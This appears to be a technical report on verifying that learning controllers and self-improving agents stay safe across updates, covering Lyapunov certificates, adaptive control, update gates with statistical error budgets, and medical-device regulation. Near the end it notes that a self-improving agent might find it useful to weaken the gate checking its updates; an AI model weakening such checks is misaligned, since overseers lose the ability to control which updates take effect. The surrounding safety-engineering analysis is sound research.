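For a single matrix, a standard calculation shows whether repeated multiplication keeps the state bounded. Vincent Blondel and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2000 that the same question for pairs of matrices is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every pair, whether all products of the two matrices, in any order and of any length, stay within some bound. They reduced the emptiness problem for probabilistic automata to this one, with a sequence of matrices corresponding to a word.

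The undecidable cases are all borderline. If the products shrink towards zero at a steady rate, a verifier can confirm this by checking all products of length 1, 2, 3 and so on until every product of some length shrinks every state. If some sequence of policies makes the state grow exponentially when repeated, a similar search finds it. Either search may take a very long time.

### Two kinds of certificate that survive updates

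One remedy is to use a single certificate for every policy in the region, either one invariant or one function V(s) that does not depend on the parameters. It then doesn't matter when the policy changes, or by how much, provided the parameters stay in the region. But a shared certificate may not exist, even when every policy is safe on its own. For example, no bounded set containing (1, 0) is invariant under both A₁ and A₂.

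In Mallik and Žikelić's example, a shared certificate is easy to find. Suppose a is still at most 0.375, but u is now a correction that the agent learns and adds to its action. Fixing u at −0.125 in the formula for V and dropping the tiny constant gives W(s) = 0.011s + 0.125. W does not rise on average for any u in the region. W is at most 0.158 at the start and at least 1.115 at unsafe states, so the chance of an accident is at most about 14% under any learning rule that keeps u in the region.

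The alternative is to let the certificate depend on the parameters, but require that it not rise when they change. Every update from θ to θ′ must satisfy

V(s, θ′) ≤ V(s, θ)

For invariants, the equivalent requirement is that the new policy's invariant contain the state in which the update happens. This approach can work where no shared certificate exists, but the verifier has to know something about the updates. The original V(s, u) falls when u rises, so it remains valid for a learner that only raises u. Limited decreases in u are also acceptable. If they total at most 0.5 over the learner's lifetime, they add at most 0.5 to V, and the chance of an accident is at most (0.283 + 0.5)/1.115, or about 70%. This guarantee is poor but still meets the paper's specification.

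Lechner and colleagues' theorem provides a shared certificate because one invariant covers every weight vector in the box at every step. In *SafeAdapt*, the cells without holes serve as such an invariant for an agent that always takes its highest-rated action.

Lechner and colleagues sketch a method for safe exploration that instead moves the box after each update. It projects the new means onto the old box, then searches for a new safe ε around them. The new box can extend beyond the old one, so it needs a new proof with a new invariant. The method is sound if every run starts again from an allowed starting state. But an agent that keeps running might be in a state that the old invariant contains and the new one does not. Requiring the new invariant to contain the old one would rule this out.

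The parameter values in a parametric Markov chain stay fixed throughout a run, so a proof about every value in a region doesn't generally allow for updates during the run. Parameter lifting, a common proof method that Tim Quatmann and colleagues introduced in 2016, does allow for them, largely as a side effect. Junges, Jansen and colleagues use it to prove that no policy with a given amount of memory does better than some threshold. The method took 1 second on a loading task with eight memory states but exceeded the 30-minute time limit on a maze with two.

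Parameter lifting simplifies the problem by allowing each state to have its own parameter values from the region. The robot's two junctions can then have different values of p, and the guaranteed probability of getting through falls from 0.24 to 0.16. The lower figure is needlessly pessimistic for a fixed policy but exactly right for a learner that may update between the junctions.

The usual way to reduce the pessimism is to split the region and verify each part separately. With p from 0.4 to 0.5 in one part and from 0.5 to 0.6 in the other, parameter lifting guarantees a probability of at least 0.2 in both. This bound holds for every fixed policy, but an update from 0.4 to 0.6 crosses from one part to the other and lowers the true probability to 0.16.

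Mallik and Žikelić also split the parameter space into boxes to map which values meet a specification, and they compute a separate certificate for each box. In two of their three tests on random walks, the faster of two solvers classified at least 87.5% of the space in 83 and 177 seconds. In the third, it classified 85% in 91 seconds but could not reach 87.5% within 15 minutes. A learner whose updates cross from one box to another would need a further proof that the certificate does not rise at the crossing.

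## Invariants that the update rule itself preserves

The form of some learning rules' updates keeps the parameters inside a fixed region without a projection step or any outside check. The proofs can be short enough to do by hand, but the region they establish is not always small enough to be useful.

### A box around every Q-table

If a Q-learner has rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9, step sizes α between 0 and 1, and initial ratings between 0 and 10, then its ratings always stay between 0 and 10. The proof is by induction. Suppose every rating is in this range before an update. The update changes one rating to (1 − α) times its old value plus α times the target r + 0.9 max_b Q(s′, b). The target is at least 0 and at most 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the new rating is a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 10 and also lies in that range. The other ratings don't change.

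The condition on α is necessary. With α = 1.5, a rating of 10 and a target of 0 would give −5.

*Switching Theory for Q-Learning* (2026) states the general bound that the absolute value of a rating never exceeds the larger of the biggest initial rating and R/(1 − γ), where R is the biggest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. The paper credits Gosavi (2006) with the first proof that the ratings stay bounded. *A Smooth Polynomial Lyapunov Certificate for Convergence of Q-Learning* (2024) uses the same induction for variants that replace the maximum with a weighted average of the next state's ratings.

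The proof assumes nothing about the environment except the range of its rewards, so it holds even if an adversary chooses every experience. But it can't show that an agent is safe, because the box excludes no greedy policy. For any policy, however bad, the box contains a table that gives 10 to the action the policy chooses in each state and 0 to every other action. An agent that has this table and takes its highest-rated action will follow that policy. The box is still useful for other purposes, such as ruling out numerical overflow, and *Switching Theory for Q-Learning* relies on it throughout its analysis of convergence.

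Facts about particular rewards can give a more useful invariant. Suppose that in some state a forbidden action always ends the run with reward 0, while another action always earns at least 0.5. If their ratings start at 0 and 0.5, the forbidden action's rating stays at 0 because its target is always 0, and the other's never falls below 0.5 because its target is always at least that high. A greedy agent will therefore never take the forbidden action in that state, however long it learns, although an agent that explores at random still might.

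### Baird's example

The averaging argument applies only when each rating has its own entry. Large problems have too many states for that, so learners use function approximation, computing values from a smaller set of shared weights. Updating one state's value then changes the values of others.

One weight is enough to cause trouble. Let one state have value w and lead to another with value 2w, with no reward. Updating the value of the starting state gives

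w ← w + α(0.9 × 2w − w) = (1 + 0.8α)w

With α = 0.1, each such update increases w by 8%, although the correct value is 0. The update raises the target more than it raises the estimate, so the gap between them grows.

*Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives the best-known example of this kind. Several outer states all lead to a central state, which leads back to itself, and every reward is 0. Outer state i has value w₀ + 2wᵢ, and the central state has value 2w₀ + w_c. These weights can represent any state values, including the correct ones. But with six outer states and a discount factor of 0.9, repeatedly updating all seven states together makes the weights swing between positive and negative with ever-increasing size, from almost any starting weights and with any step size. A table would converge to the correct values on the same data.

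The problem depends on which states the learner trains on. These updates treat all seven states equally, but an agent acting in this environment would spend nearly all its time in the central state. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, Gordon studied two algorithms that learn from the agent's own behaviour, SARSA(0) and V(0), which the backgammon program TD-Gammon used. Their weights may oscillate forever but must converge to a bounded region. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (2025) proves that Q-learning with linear function approximation converges to a bounded set in a mean-square sense. A mean-square bound limits the probability of very large weights but doesn't rule them out in a particular run. As with the Q-table, a bounded region may also contain terrible policies.

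### Proving the controller and its update law together

Researchers in adaptive control, which adjusts controllers while they run, have worked on this problem since the 1950s. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the early interest to autopilots for aircraft flying in widely varying conditions. The "MIT rule" of 1958 adjusted the controller by gradient descent on its error, but engineers found that this could make the system unstable. They then began to choose update laws for which they could prove the system stable.

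The simplest case has one number x for the plant (the system under control) and one gain θ for the learner. In this derivation a prime means a rate of change. The plant obeys

x′ = ax + u

where u is the agent's action and a is an unknown constant. The designer wants x to follow a reference model x_m′ = −mx_m + r, where r is a command signal and m > 0 is the model's decay rate. The agent's action is u = −θx + r. With the gain θ* = a + m, the plant would behave exactly like the model, but the agent doesn't know a. It adjusts θ using the tracking error e = x − x_m:

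θ′ = γex

Here γ is the speed of learning, not a discount factor. Subtracting the model from the plant gives

e′ = −me − (θ − θ*)x

Now define

V = e²/2 + (θ − θ*)²/(2γ)

Its rate of change is ee′ + (θ − θ*)θ′/γ. Substituting for e′ and θ′ gives

V′ = −me² − (θ − θ*)ex + (θ − θ*)ex = −me²

This update law is chosen so that the terms containing the unknown θ* cancel. V, called a Lyapunov function, never rises, so the joint states where V is at most its starting value V₀ form an invariant. Within it, |e| is at most √(2V₀) and θ stays within √(2γV₀) of θ*. If the command signal is bounded, the error also tends to zero.

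Suppose a = m = γ = 1 and r = 0, with x starting at 2, x_m at 0 and θ at 0. The ideal gain θ* is 2 and V₀ is 4, so θ stays between −0.83 and 4.83. With no command signal, this is the high-gain controller from the start of the report. The formula for its path shows that x rises to 2.24 before the gain is large enough to stop its growth, then goes to zero as θ approaches 3.24. The Lyapunov proof correctly bounds the gain but does not give its final value. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that θ is guaranteed to converge to θ* only if the signals vary enough, a condition called persistent excitation.

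The invariant also includes many gains that would be unsafe if kept forever. Any gain below 1, including the learner's initial gain of 0, lets x grow exponentially. A safe region of parameters would have to exclude these gains, but the joint proof allows them because the learner won't keep them for long.

A designer can't calculate V₀ exactly without knowing a. But if a is known to lie between 0 and 2, then θ* lies between 1 and 3, V₀ is at most 6.5, and the tracking error never exceeds 3.61. The versions for larger systems also assume that there are fixed gains that would make the plant match the model, and that the designer knows in which direction the action pushes.

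### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT showed that these proofs could easily fail under real conditions. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) simulates a plant that the designer believes obeys y′ = −y + 2u. The action first passes through a fast, well-damped lag that the designer's model leaves out. The learner adjusts a gain on the command and a feedback gain on the measured output. A feedback gain of 1 matches the reference model.

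With the lag, any feedback gain above about 17 is unstable, whereas every positive gain would be stable if the designer's model were right. A bound on the gain therefore matters much more than the original proof suggests.

| Command | Disturbance added to the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
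| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | Constant 3 | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the plant delays the signal by half a cycle. Feedback that should oppose the error then reinforces it, and the growing gain eventually makes the loop unstable.

The last two runs are more worrying because the output looks fine for a long time. With a command of 0, the learner raises its feedback gain at a rate equal to the square of the measured output. Feedback can reduce the effect of a constant sensor error but can't remove it, so the gain never stops rising. If we treat the plant as settled while the gain drifts, the measured output is 3/(1 + 2K), where K is the feedback gain. Starting from K = 0.65, the gain then passes 17 after about 800 seconds.

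A smaller disturbance only postpones the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time. They concluded that designers should use these algorithms only where something else can guarantee stable control, such as a known backup controller. In a commentary published with the paper, Karl Johan Åström recommended monitoring the signals and, when they carry too little information, either adding perturbations or switching learning off.

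### Dead zones, leakage and projection

A disturbance can break the scalar proof when the error is small. If the plant is x′ = ax + u + v, with |v| ≤ d, the rate of change of V becomes −me² + ev. This is negative when |e| > d/m, but it can be positive when |e| is smaller. The learner is then adjusting its gain in response to the disturbance, which contains no information about the plant.

A dead zone stops learning whenever |e| is at most d/m, so the gain changes only while V is falling and can't drift away. The designer has to know d, since a threshold set too low makes drift possible again. Even with the right threshold, the error may never shrink below d/m. *Partial-State DADS Control for Matched Unmodeled Dynamics* (2025) presents a modern version and proves robustness for a special class of systems, but leaves open which other nonlinear systems allow it.

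Leakage instead pulls the gain steadily back towards zero:

θ′ = γ(ex − σθ)

Here σ is a small positive constant. The correction makes V fall whenever the error or the gain is large enough, so both stay bounded, even if the designer doesn't know d. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such corrections to regularisation in machine learning, which penalises large weights. The correction also acts when there is no disturbance. In the example with a = 1 and no command signal, σ = 0.01 makes the gain settle at 1 and leaves x at 0.1 or −0.1, whereas the original rule brings x to zero.

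With projection, the designer specifies a set that the learner's parameters must not leave. *Projection Operator in Adaptive Systems* (Lavretsky, Gibson and Annaswamy, 2011) analyses a smooth version that uses one convex set inside another. Inside the inner set, learning proceeds as usual. Between the two boundaries, the operator removes a growing share of any outward movement, reaching all of it at the outer boundary. The parameters therefore never leave the outer set, whatever the plant does. If θ* is in the inner set, the correction also never increases V′, so the original stability proof still holds.

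Bounding the parameters does not guarantee that the whole system stays bounded if the bound allows gains that make the real plant unstable. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that projection keeps the whole system bounded for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's. The limit on the gain must be high enough to include the ideal gain for every plant the designer considers possible, and low enough that the real plant, including its hidden lag, is stable when the gain stays at the limit.

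In the proof, a large error quickly pushes the gain close to its limit. Near that limit, the system behaves almost like a fixed, stable one, so the error shrinks again. The theorem holds for any bounded command signal, but it doesn't cover the last three runs in the table because the model has no sensor disturbance.

### Repairing the scalar learner

The original learner is x′ = (1.5 − θ)x, where x′ is the next value of x. As we saw earlier, projecting its gain θ onto the range from 0.6 to 2.4 keeps |x| at most 10, so the joint invariant is the rectangle |x| ≤ 10, 0.6 ≤ θ ≤ 2.4. Within this rectangle |x′| is at most 9, so the learner stays inside it even with a disturbance of up to 1 at every step or, with no disturbance, a coefficient anywhere from 1.4 to 1.6 instead of 1.5.

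But the same projection fails if the agent's measurements arrive one step late. Suppose x has been 10 for two steps and θ is 0.6. The next x is 15 − 6 = 9, and the update raises θ to its upper limit, 2.4. The next two values of x are −10.5 and −37.35. With this delay, a fixed gain stabilizes the system only if it is between 0.5 and 1, so the designer would need a narrower range and a new proof that includes the delay.

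We can also change the update so that it preserves the rectangle without projection. After moving from x to x′, let the learner set

θ′ = θ + xx′/(1 + x²)

Since x′ = (1.5 − θ)x, each update shrinks the distance from θ to 1.5 by a factor of 1 + x². Starting from x = 10 and θ = 0.6, one step takes the gain θ to 1.491 and x to 9, and the next step takes x to 0.08. The original rule overshoots because its update grows with x². Dividing the update by 1 + x² prevents this.

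Annaswamy and Fradkov give the general theorem for this kind of discrete-time update. Without noise, the distance between the estimated and true parameters never increases. In the scalar example, a disturbance v can move θ by up to |v|/2 per update, so a learner in a noisy environment may still need projection or a dead zone.

### Neural networks that learn while they control

A network whose hidden layers stay fixed is mathematically close to the scalar example. The hidden layers turn x into a list of signals μ(x), and the learner adjusts only the weights W that combine them. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes a controller that uses such a network to cancel an unknown part of the plant's dynamics. Its Lyapunov function adds the squared tracking error to the squared error in the weights, and its update multiplies the tracking error by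 μ(x). The terms with unknown weights cancel as before, leaving the approximation error ε, the part of the dynamics that no choice of W can represent. This error acts like a disturbance, so the result is a bounded tracking error rather than one that tends to zero.

The proof also can't simply assume that the neural networks' inputs stay bounded, because that is part of what it has to prove. A neural network can approximate an unknown function well on a bounded set of inputs, but the inputs stay in that set only if the controller works. *Online Identification using Adaptive Laws and Neural Networks* (2025), which studies several quadrotors carrying a shared load, therefore includes a separate proposition that the load's errors, and so the networks' inputs, stay within bounded sets.

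Learning the hidden layers is harder because their weights multiply one another. Suppose a network's output is w₁w₂x, both weights are now 1, and the ideal value of both is 2. The ideal product is 4, but a linear approximation from the current weights gives 3. The missing 1 is the product of the two weight errors, and no linear update law cancels it. If the ideal weights were both 1.1, the missing part would be only 0.01. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) describes controllers that adapt every layer, and its analysis of them relies on this linear approximation. Their guaranteed convergence rate depends on bounds on the missing part. Networks also have many equivalent weight settings, so the weights can be free to move in some directions without changing the output.

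Several recent controllers still obtain a joint certificate under assumptions of this kind.

| Controller | What learns online | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) | One selected layer, after an actuator fault | Tracking error eventually stays within a bound |
| *LyLA-Therm* (2025) | A deep network, with random noise in its updates | Tracking and weight errors eventually stay within a bound, with some probability |
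| Satharasi, Ogri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States* | Unknown plant parameters, alongside a near-optimal policy | Stability and safety |

The first two guarantees may be too weak for a safety specification. "Eventually within a bound" permits a large error early on, and the bound may depend on unknown ideal weights and approximation errors. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* assumes that ideal weights exist for the chosen layer. To prove that a drone stays two metres from a wall, an engineer needs a numerical bound that holds from the start.

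Satharasi and colleagues address safety more directly by adding to the system a "barrier state" that grows without limit as the plant approaches an unsafe state. If the barrier state stays bounded, the plant never becomes unsafe. Their Lyapunov function includes the barrier state. They test the controller in simulations of obstacle avoidance. The guarantee covers plants of known form with uncertain parameters, which is a narrower problem than learning arbitrary dynamics.

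A bigger network does not necessarily give a better guarantee. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability when unmodelled dynamics are below a threshold. Adding layers or units may make the network's model more accurate, but it can also make the network more sensitive to its inputs, which lowers the threshold. The paper leaves the size of this trade-off to future research.

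Many certificates for learned controllers don't cover learning itself. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) gives a Lyapunov certificate for the policy from a chosen learning iteration, but keeps that policy fixed throughout deployment. The paper states that its theorem does not establish stability during updates.

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) aims to keep every successive policy stabilising. It fixes a function V of the plant's state and a region Ω, and requires each new policy to keep the plant in Ω and make V fall at every step. V and Ω don't depend on the weights, so they serve as one certificate for every policy that meets these conditions. The method enforces the conditions during training by constraining the weights, because the update rule alone doesn't guarantee them.

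## Checking each update before it takes effect

If the update rule alone does not keep the agent safe, a designer can put a check between the learner and the policy in use. This update gate receives the proposed parameters θ′ and tries to prove that they meet the specification. If the proof succeeds, the agent switches to θ′. Otherwise it keeps the current parameters θ. If the first policy is safe and the gate is sound, then by induction every policy the agent uses is safe. If the agent updates in the middle of a run, the gate must also check that the new policy's invariant contains the current state.

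Predicting which weights a learner will reach may be PSPACE-hard, but the gate doesn't need to do this. Once the learner proposes new weights, a verifier can examine them like those of any frozen policy. This check doesn't require trusting the training data or knowing the learning rule.

This approach requires verifying every update. If a learner produces ten updates a second and a proof takes a minute, the verifier can check only one update in 600. Meanwhile, the agent acts on an older policy, which may be dangerous if the environment has changed. An incomplete verifier will also reject some safe updates.

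### Reusing an old proof

After a small update, much of the previous proof may still work. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) start from a proof that gives each layer a set containing every output it can produce from the allowed inputs. The retrained network is safe if each new layer maps the previous layer's set into its own set and the last layer produces only safe outputs. Each check involves a single layer, and the checks can run in parallel.

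This often succeeds because the stored sets are larger than they need to be. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, the old proof bounds a neuron's output at 12, but an exact calculation shows that the output cannot exceed 6.2, even for a slightly wider range of inputs. They also tested the approach on part of a steering network for a one-tenth-scale car. After retraining, verification took between 4% and 38% of the original time, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. In the worst case, none of the old proof can be reused and the whole network needs a new one.

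When an exact verifier can't prove a property at once, it usually splits the problem into two cases, one where some ReLU's input is negative and one where it is not, and keeps splitting until it has settled every case, which produces a tree of cases. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) start the proof for an updated network from the original network's tree, after removing the splits that helped least. On networks whose weights had been rounded to fewer bits, this made verification 2.4 times as fast on average for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for aircraft collision avoidance. But when they changed every weight at random by 10%, it was slower than starting afresh on four of five networks.

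They also prove how far the last layer can change before the old tree stops working. Suppose the old proof shows that the output stays at least 2 above its safety limit, and that the vector of signals entering the last layer never has a length above 10. A change of size 0.2 in the output's weights can then move the output by at most 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the old tree still proves safety. A gate can accept any update up to that size by measuring only the size of the change. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) similarly verifies a network with interval weights once, then reuses the result for updates that stay inside the intervals, which form a safe region.

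If a controller's certificate no longer works, the gate can try to repair it before rejecting the update. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) represents the certificate as a neural network and first adjusts only its last layer, using a linear program. If that fails, the method also adjusts the policy, and as a last resort it retrains both on the new set of states.

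Reuse does not always save time. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studied a related technique that shares stored bounds among different questions about a network. The benefit varied widely with the network and its training, and the technique sometimes slowed verification.

### An error budget for a lifetime of updates

When a proof cannot be found, a gate can run a statistical test. It accepts an update only if a bad update would have at most a small probability α of producing results that good. Setting α to 5% for every test gives no lasting guarantee. If each bad update independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one has passed exceeds 50% after 14 bad updates and 99% after 90.

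Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, spread a fixed error budget over all the tests. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Test number k gets an allowance α_k, which the gate must set before seeing the test's data, and the allowances add up to at most δ. Whatever happened before, test k wrongly accepts an update with probability at most α_k. The probability of ever accepting one that is not an improvement is therefore at most the sum of the allowances, and so at most δ. One suitable choice is

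α_k = 6δ/(π²k²)

which adds up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Failed tests use up their allowances too.

Later tests need more evidence because their allowances are smaller. The table shows how many fresh samples Hoeffding's inequality requires to confirm a measured lead of two percentage points when δ is 0.05.

| Update | Allowance | Samples, against a fixed standard | Paired samples, against the old policy |
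|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 4,400 | 17,500 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 10,100 | 40,500 |
| 100 | 0.00030% | 15,900 | 63,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000030% | 21,600 | 86,500 |

Comparing two policies takes four times as many samples because the difference between two scores can range from −1 to 1, while a single score ranges from 0 to 1. The number of samples needed per test grows slowly, but the first thousand tests against a fixed standard still take about 19 million samples in total. Even then, an update that is truly two points better would fail about half the time because its measured lead would be below two points.

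Testing for rare accidents requires far more data. To show that a policy's accident rate is below 1 in 100,000, the first test requires about 350,000 trials without an accident, and the thousandth requires about 1.7 million.

In one run on an image classifier, Wu and colleagues' gate accepted an update that raised measured accuracy by 11.9 points, then rejected another that had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain in the test. Each test took about 31 seconds, compared with roughly 70 minutes to train each round's three candidates. The tests drew images at random from a fixed pool, so the guarantee applies to accuracy on that pool and not on new images.

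Learning can eventually stop under a fixed lifetime budget. Suppose no test result is more than L times as likely for a real improvement as for a useless update. Then a real improvement passes test k with probability at most Lα_k, so the expected number of updates the gate will ever accept is at most Lδ. This limit may be extremely large, but the budget can slow learning much sooner. Wu and colleagues calculated that, for one of their simulated improvements, any test using 512 samples would have had at most a 14.6% chance of detecting it at the tenth attempt.

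In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) use a weaker criterion, the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse than the version they replace. Under this criterion, accepting more updates makes more of the budget available. They tested gates on language-model agents that revise their own prompts, memory and workflows over 30 rounds. With a gate that accepted any update that scored higher, 45.59% of accepted updates were not improvements, compared with 2.78% for their method. Of two gates with lifetime budgets, one accepted no updates and the other accepted three across all runs.

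The careless gate still ended with nearly the same average gain, 23.6 points against 24.8. The formal guarantee is also loose, since the settings allowed up to 30% of accepted updates to lose ten points or more. That may be tolerable for an agent that answers questions, but not for one whose errors can injure people.

### Drift through acceptable steps

Few updates improve everything, so gates often permit a small loss. These losses can add up if each update only has to be almost as good as its predecessor. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep, after the same problem in drug trials. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for diagnostic software. Under the paper's approval rule, an update could lose up to five points of sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software detects) if it gained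 specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), or the reverse.

The simulated developer made each update 2.5 points worse than the previous one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each update is acceptable compared with the one before, but 20 such updates lower both measures by 12.5 points. When the gate compared each update only with its predecessor, the software consistently deteriorated. Requiring each update to strictly improve one fixed score would prevent this, apart from errors in the tests, but would also rule out useful trade-offs between measures.

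Comparing every update with the original version causes a different problem, since an update can pass even if it erases everything the agent has learned. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose success rate rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%. The last version passes because it is within five points of the original.

Feng and colleagues instead compare each update with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure. Each comparison can use the full error allowance because a bad update is approved only if it passes every comparison, including at least one it should fail. The guarantee limits the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window, which was 15 time steps in their simulations. Extending the window to cover the software's whole life would use up the error budget. Ma and Wu keep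 one reference policy for each old task and replace it only when the test shows the new policy is at least as good.

These guarantees assume that the data keep coming from the same distribution, which is not true in a changing environment. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that online hypothesis tests control the error rate only if this assumption holds over the entire period.

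### What a strict gate costs the learner

Ma and Wu argue that an audit of a gate should count the good updates it blocks as well as the bad ones it admits. They tested several gates in a simulator where a robot learns to push ten kinds of object to a target distance, one kind after another. All their data are synthetic. A gate had to confirm that each update improved the robot's score on the new task and lowered it by no more than five points on any protected task.

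With three comparisons, a gate based on Hoeffding's inequality needs 4,229 pairs of episodes for each, or 25,374 episodes in all. It needs this many even if the old and new policies behave identically on the old tasks, because the inequality uses only the range of possible outcomes. A gate that counts disagreements between the policies needs only 117 pairs for an old task on which they behave identically. If the new policy failed where the old one succeeded in 5% of episodes, the chance of seeing no such failure in 117 pairs would be about 0.25%.

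The table shows the results when the gates had 2,000 test episodes per update. A missed opportunity is a round in which at least one proposed update met the requirements but the agent adopted none that did. "Replay" means training on stored examples of old tasks along with the new task.

| Method | Updates adopted | Opportunities missed | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning after the first two tasks | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |
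| Training on the new task, no gate | 100% | 99.4% | 28.1% |
| Replay, no gate | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Hoeffding gate | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |
| Gate that counts disagreements | 37.1% | 60.4% | 59.6% |

Replay worked perfectly without a gate, although 5.9% of its updates missed the requirements. Those updates improved the new task too little, but none failed because the robot forgot an old task. Adding the better gate to replay therefore prevented no forgetting, and it lowered the learner's success by 40 points. The gate did protect old skills much better than training on the new task alone. The simulator makes it easy to learn a task without disturbing the others. In a large shared network, updates would probably cause more disagreements, so forgetting would be more likely and testing would take more resources.

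### Reused test data and the capacity theorem

The error budget above assumes fresh data for each test. Reusing data means less has to be collected, but it lets the learner fit the test. Suppose 1,000 candidates all guess at random on the same 500 yes-or-no questions. The best will typically score about 57%, and if it gives the same answers again, repeating the test will produce the same score. Gao and colleagues compensate by requiring stronger results on reused examples, but they have no method for calculating from the data how large the correction should be.

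*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows when reuse is safe, as part of a broader theorem about agents that change what they can learn. Such an agent might add features, layers or tools, and so enlarge the family of predictors it can choose from. A family's capacity, or VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that its members can label "yes" or "no" in every possible combination. For example, the rules that label every number above some cutoff "yes" and all others "no" have a capacity of 1. They can label any single number either way, but for any two different numbers, no cutoff labels the smaller one "yes" and the larger one "no".

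A family of predictors is learnable if some number of random examples is enough to find, with high probability, a predictor nearly as good as the family's best. The number may depend on the accuracy and confidence required, but the same number must work for every distribution of data. Wang and colleagues put every predictor that the agent's modifications could reach into one family, and prove that this family is learnable if and only if its capacity is finite.

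Suppose the capacity is at most K. With m examples, every predictor's measured error is then within about

√((K + ln(1/δ)) / m)

of its true error, up to a constant factor, with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for all the predictors at once, so the one with the lowest measured error is worse than the best by at most twice this amount. More examples make the difference as small as we like.

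Conversely, if the capacity is infinite, then for any m there are 2m inputs that the family can label in every combination. Suppose coin flips determine their labels and the learner sees m random examples. At least half of the inputs remain unseen, and the learner can only guess their labels, so on average it gets at least a quarter of all the inputs wrong, even though some predictor in the family gets them all right. So no number of examples is enough for every distribution.

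The limit on capacity has to apply to the whole family of predictors the agent can reach, not to each version of the agent separately. An agent that holds one predictor at a time has zero capacity at every moment, but the set of all predictors it could reach may have infinite capacity.

A learner with a fixed amount of memory always satisfies the theorem's condition. If its parameters take B bits, it can represent at most 2ᴮ predictors, so its capacity is at most B. For a million 32-bit weights, that limit is 32 million, which may be far too high for a useful guarantee from the available data. Wang and colleagues accept that large networks often generalise much better than these worst-case bounds suggest. Their theorem concerns average error, so it doesn't show that a learner avoids rare, disastrous mistakes.

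Their two-gate rule accepts an update only if it meets both of these conditions:

- its measured error on a validation set is lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ;
- its predictors all belong to a reference family of capacity at most K, which the designer fixed before seeing the validation data.

With high probability, ε limits the gap between measured and true error for every predictor in the reference family at once. The old and new measurements can each be off by ε, so each accepted update lowers the true error by at least τ. Because the limit covers the whole family, the agent can reuse the same validation set for any number of updates. If the error starts at 30%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 updates.

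This test can be very demanding. With 100,000 validation examples and a capacity of 1,000, ε is about 0.1 if the unspecified constant is 1. An update would then have to lower the measured error by more than 20 percentage points to pass.

The rule also assumes that the training and validation data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. An agent whose policy affects what it observes generally violates this assumption, and Wang and colleagues say that such cases need other statistical tools. The gate must stay out of the agent's control, since the agent might find it useful to weaken it. Wu and colleagues likewise protect the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget.

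### Legal approval of planned changes

Regulators can also approve a procedure for making changes instead of reviewing every update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms for medical devices. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers describe in advance the changes they expected to make and the protocol they would follow. Feng and colleagues developed their approval policies because the proposal did not specify what such a protocol should contain.

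In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If the FDA authorises a medical device together with a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. The FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The non-binding guidance recommends that a plan describe the modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them, and assess their benefits and risks. A plan can include updates that the software installs automatically. The guidance also recommends that the manufacturer state its acceptance criteria in advance, but it does not prescribe an error budget for the device's lifetime.

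The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medicine. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, and a substantial modification requires a new one. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning on the market does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires the documentation to describe these changes and the technical measures for keeping the system compliant. A certified region of parameters or an update gate could be such a measure, although the Act does not mention either.

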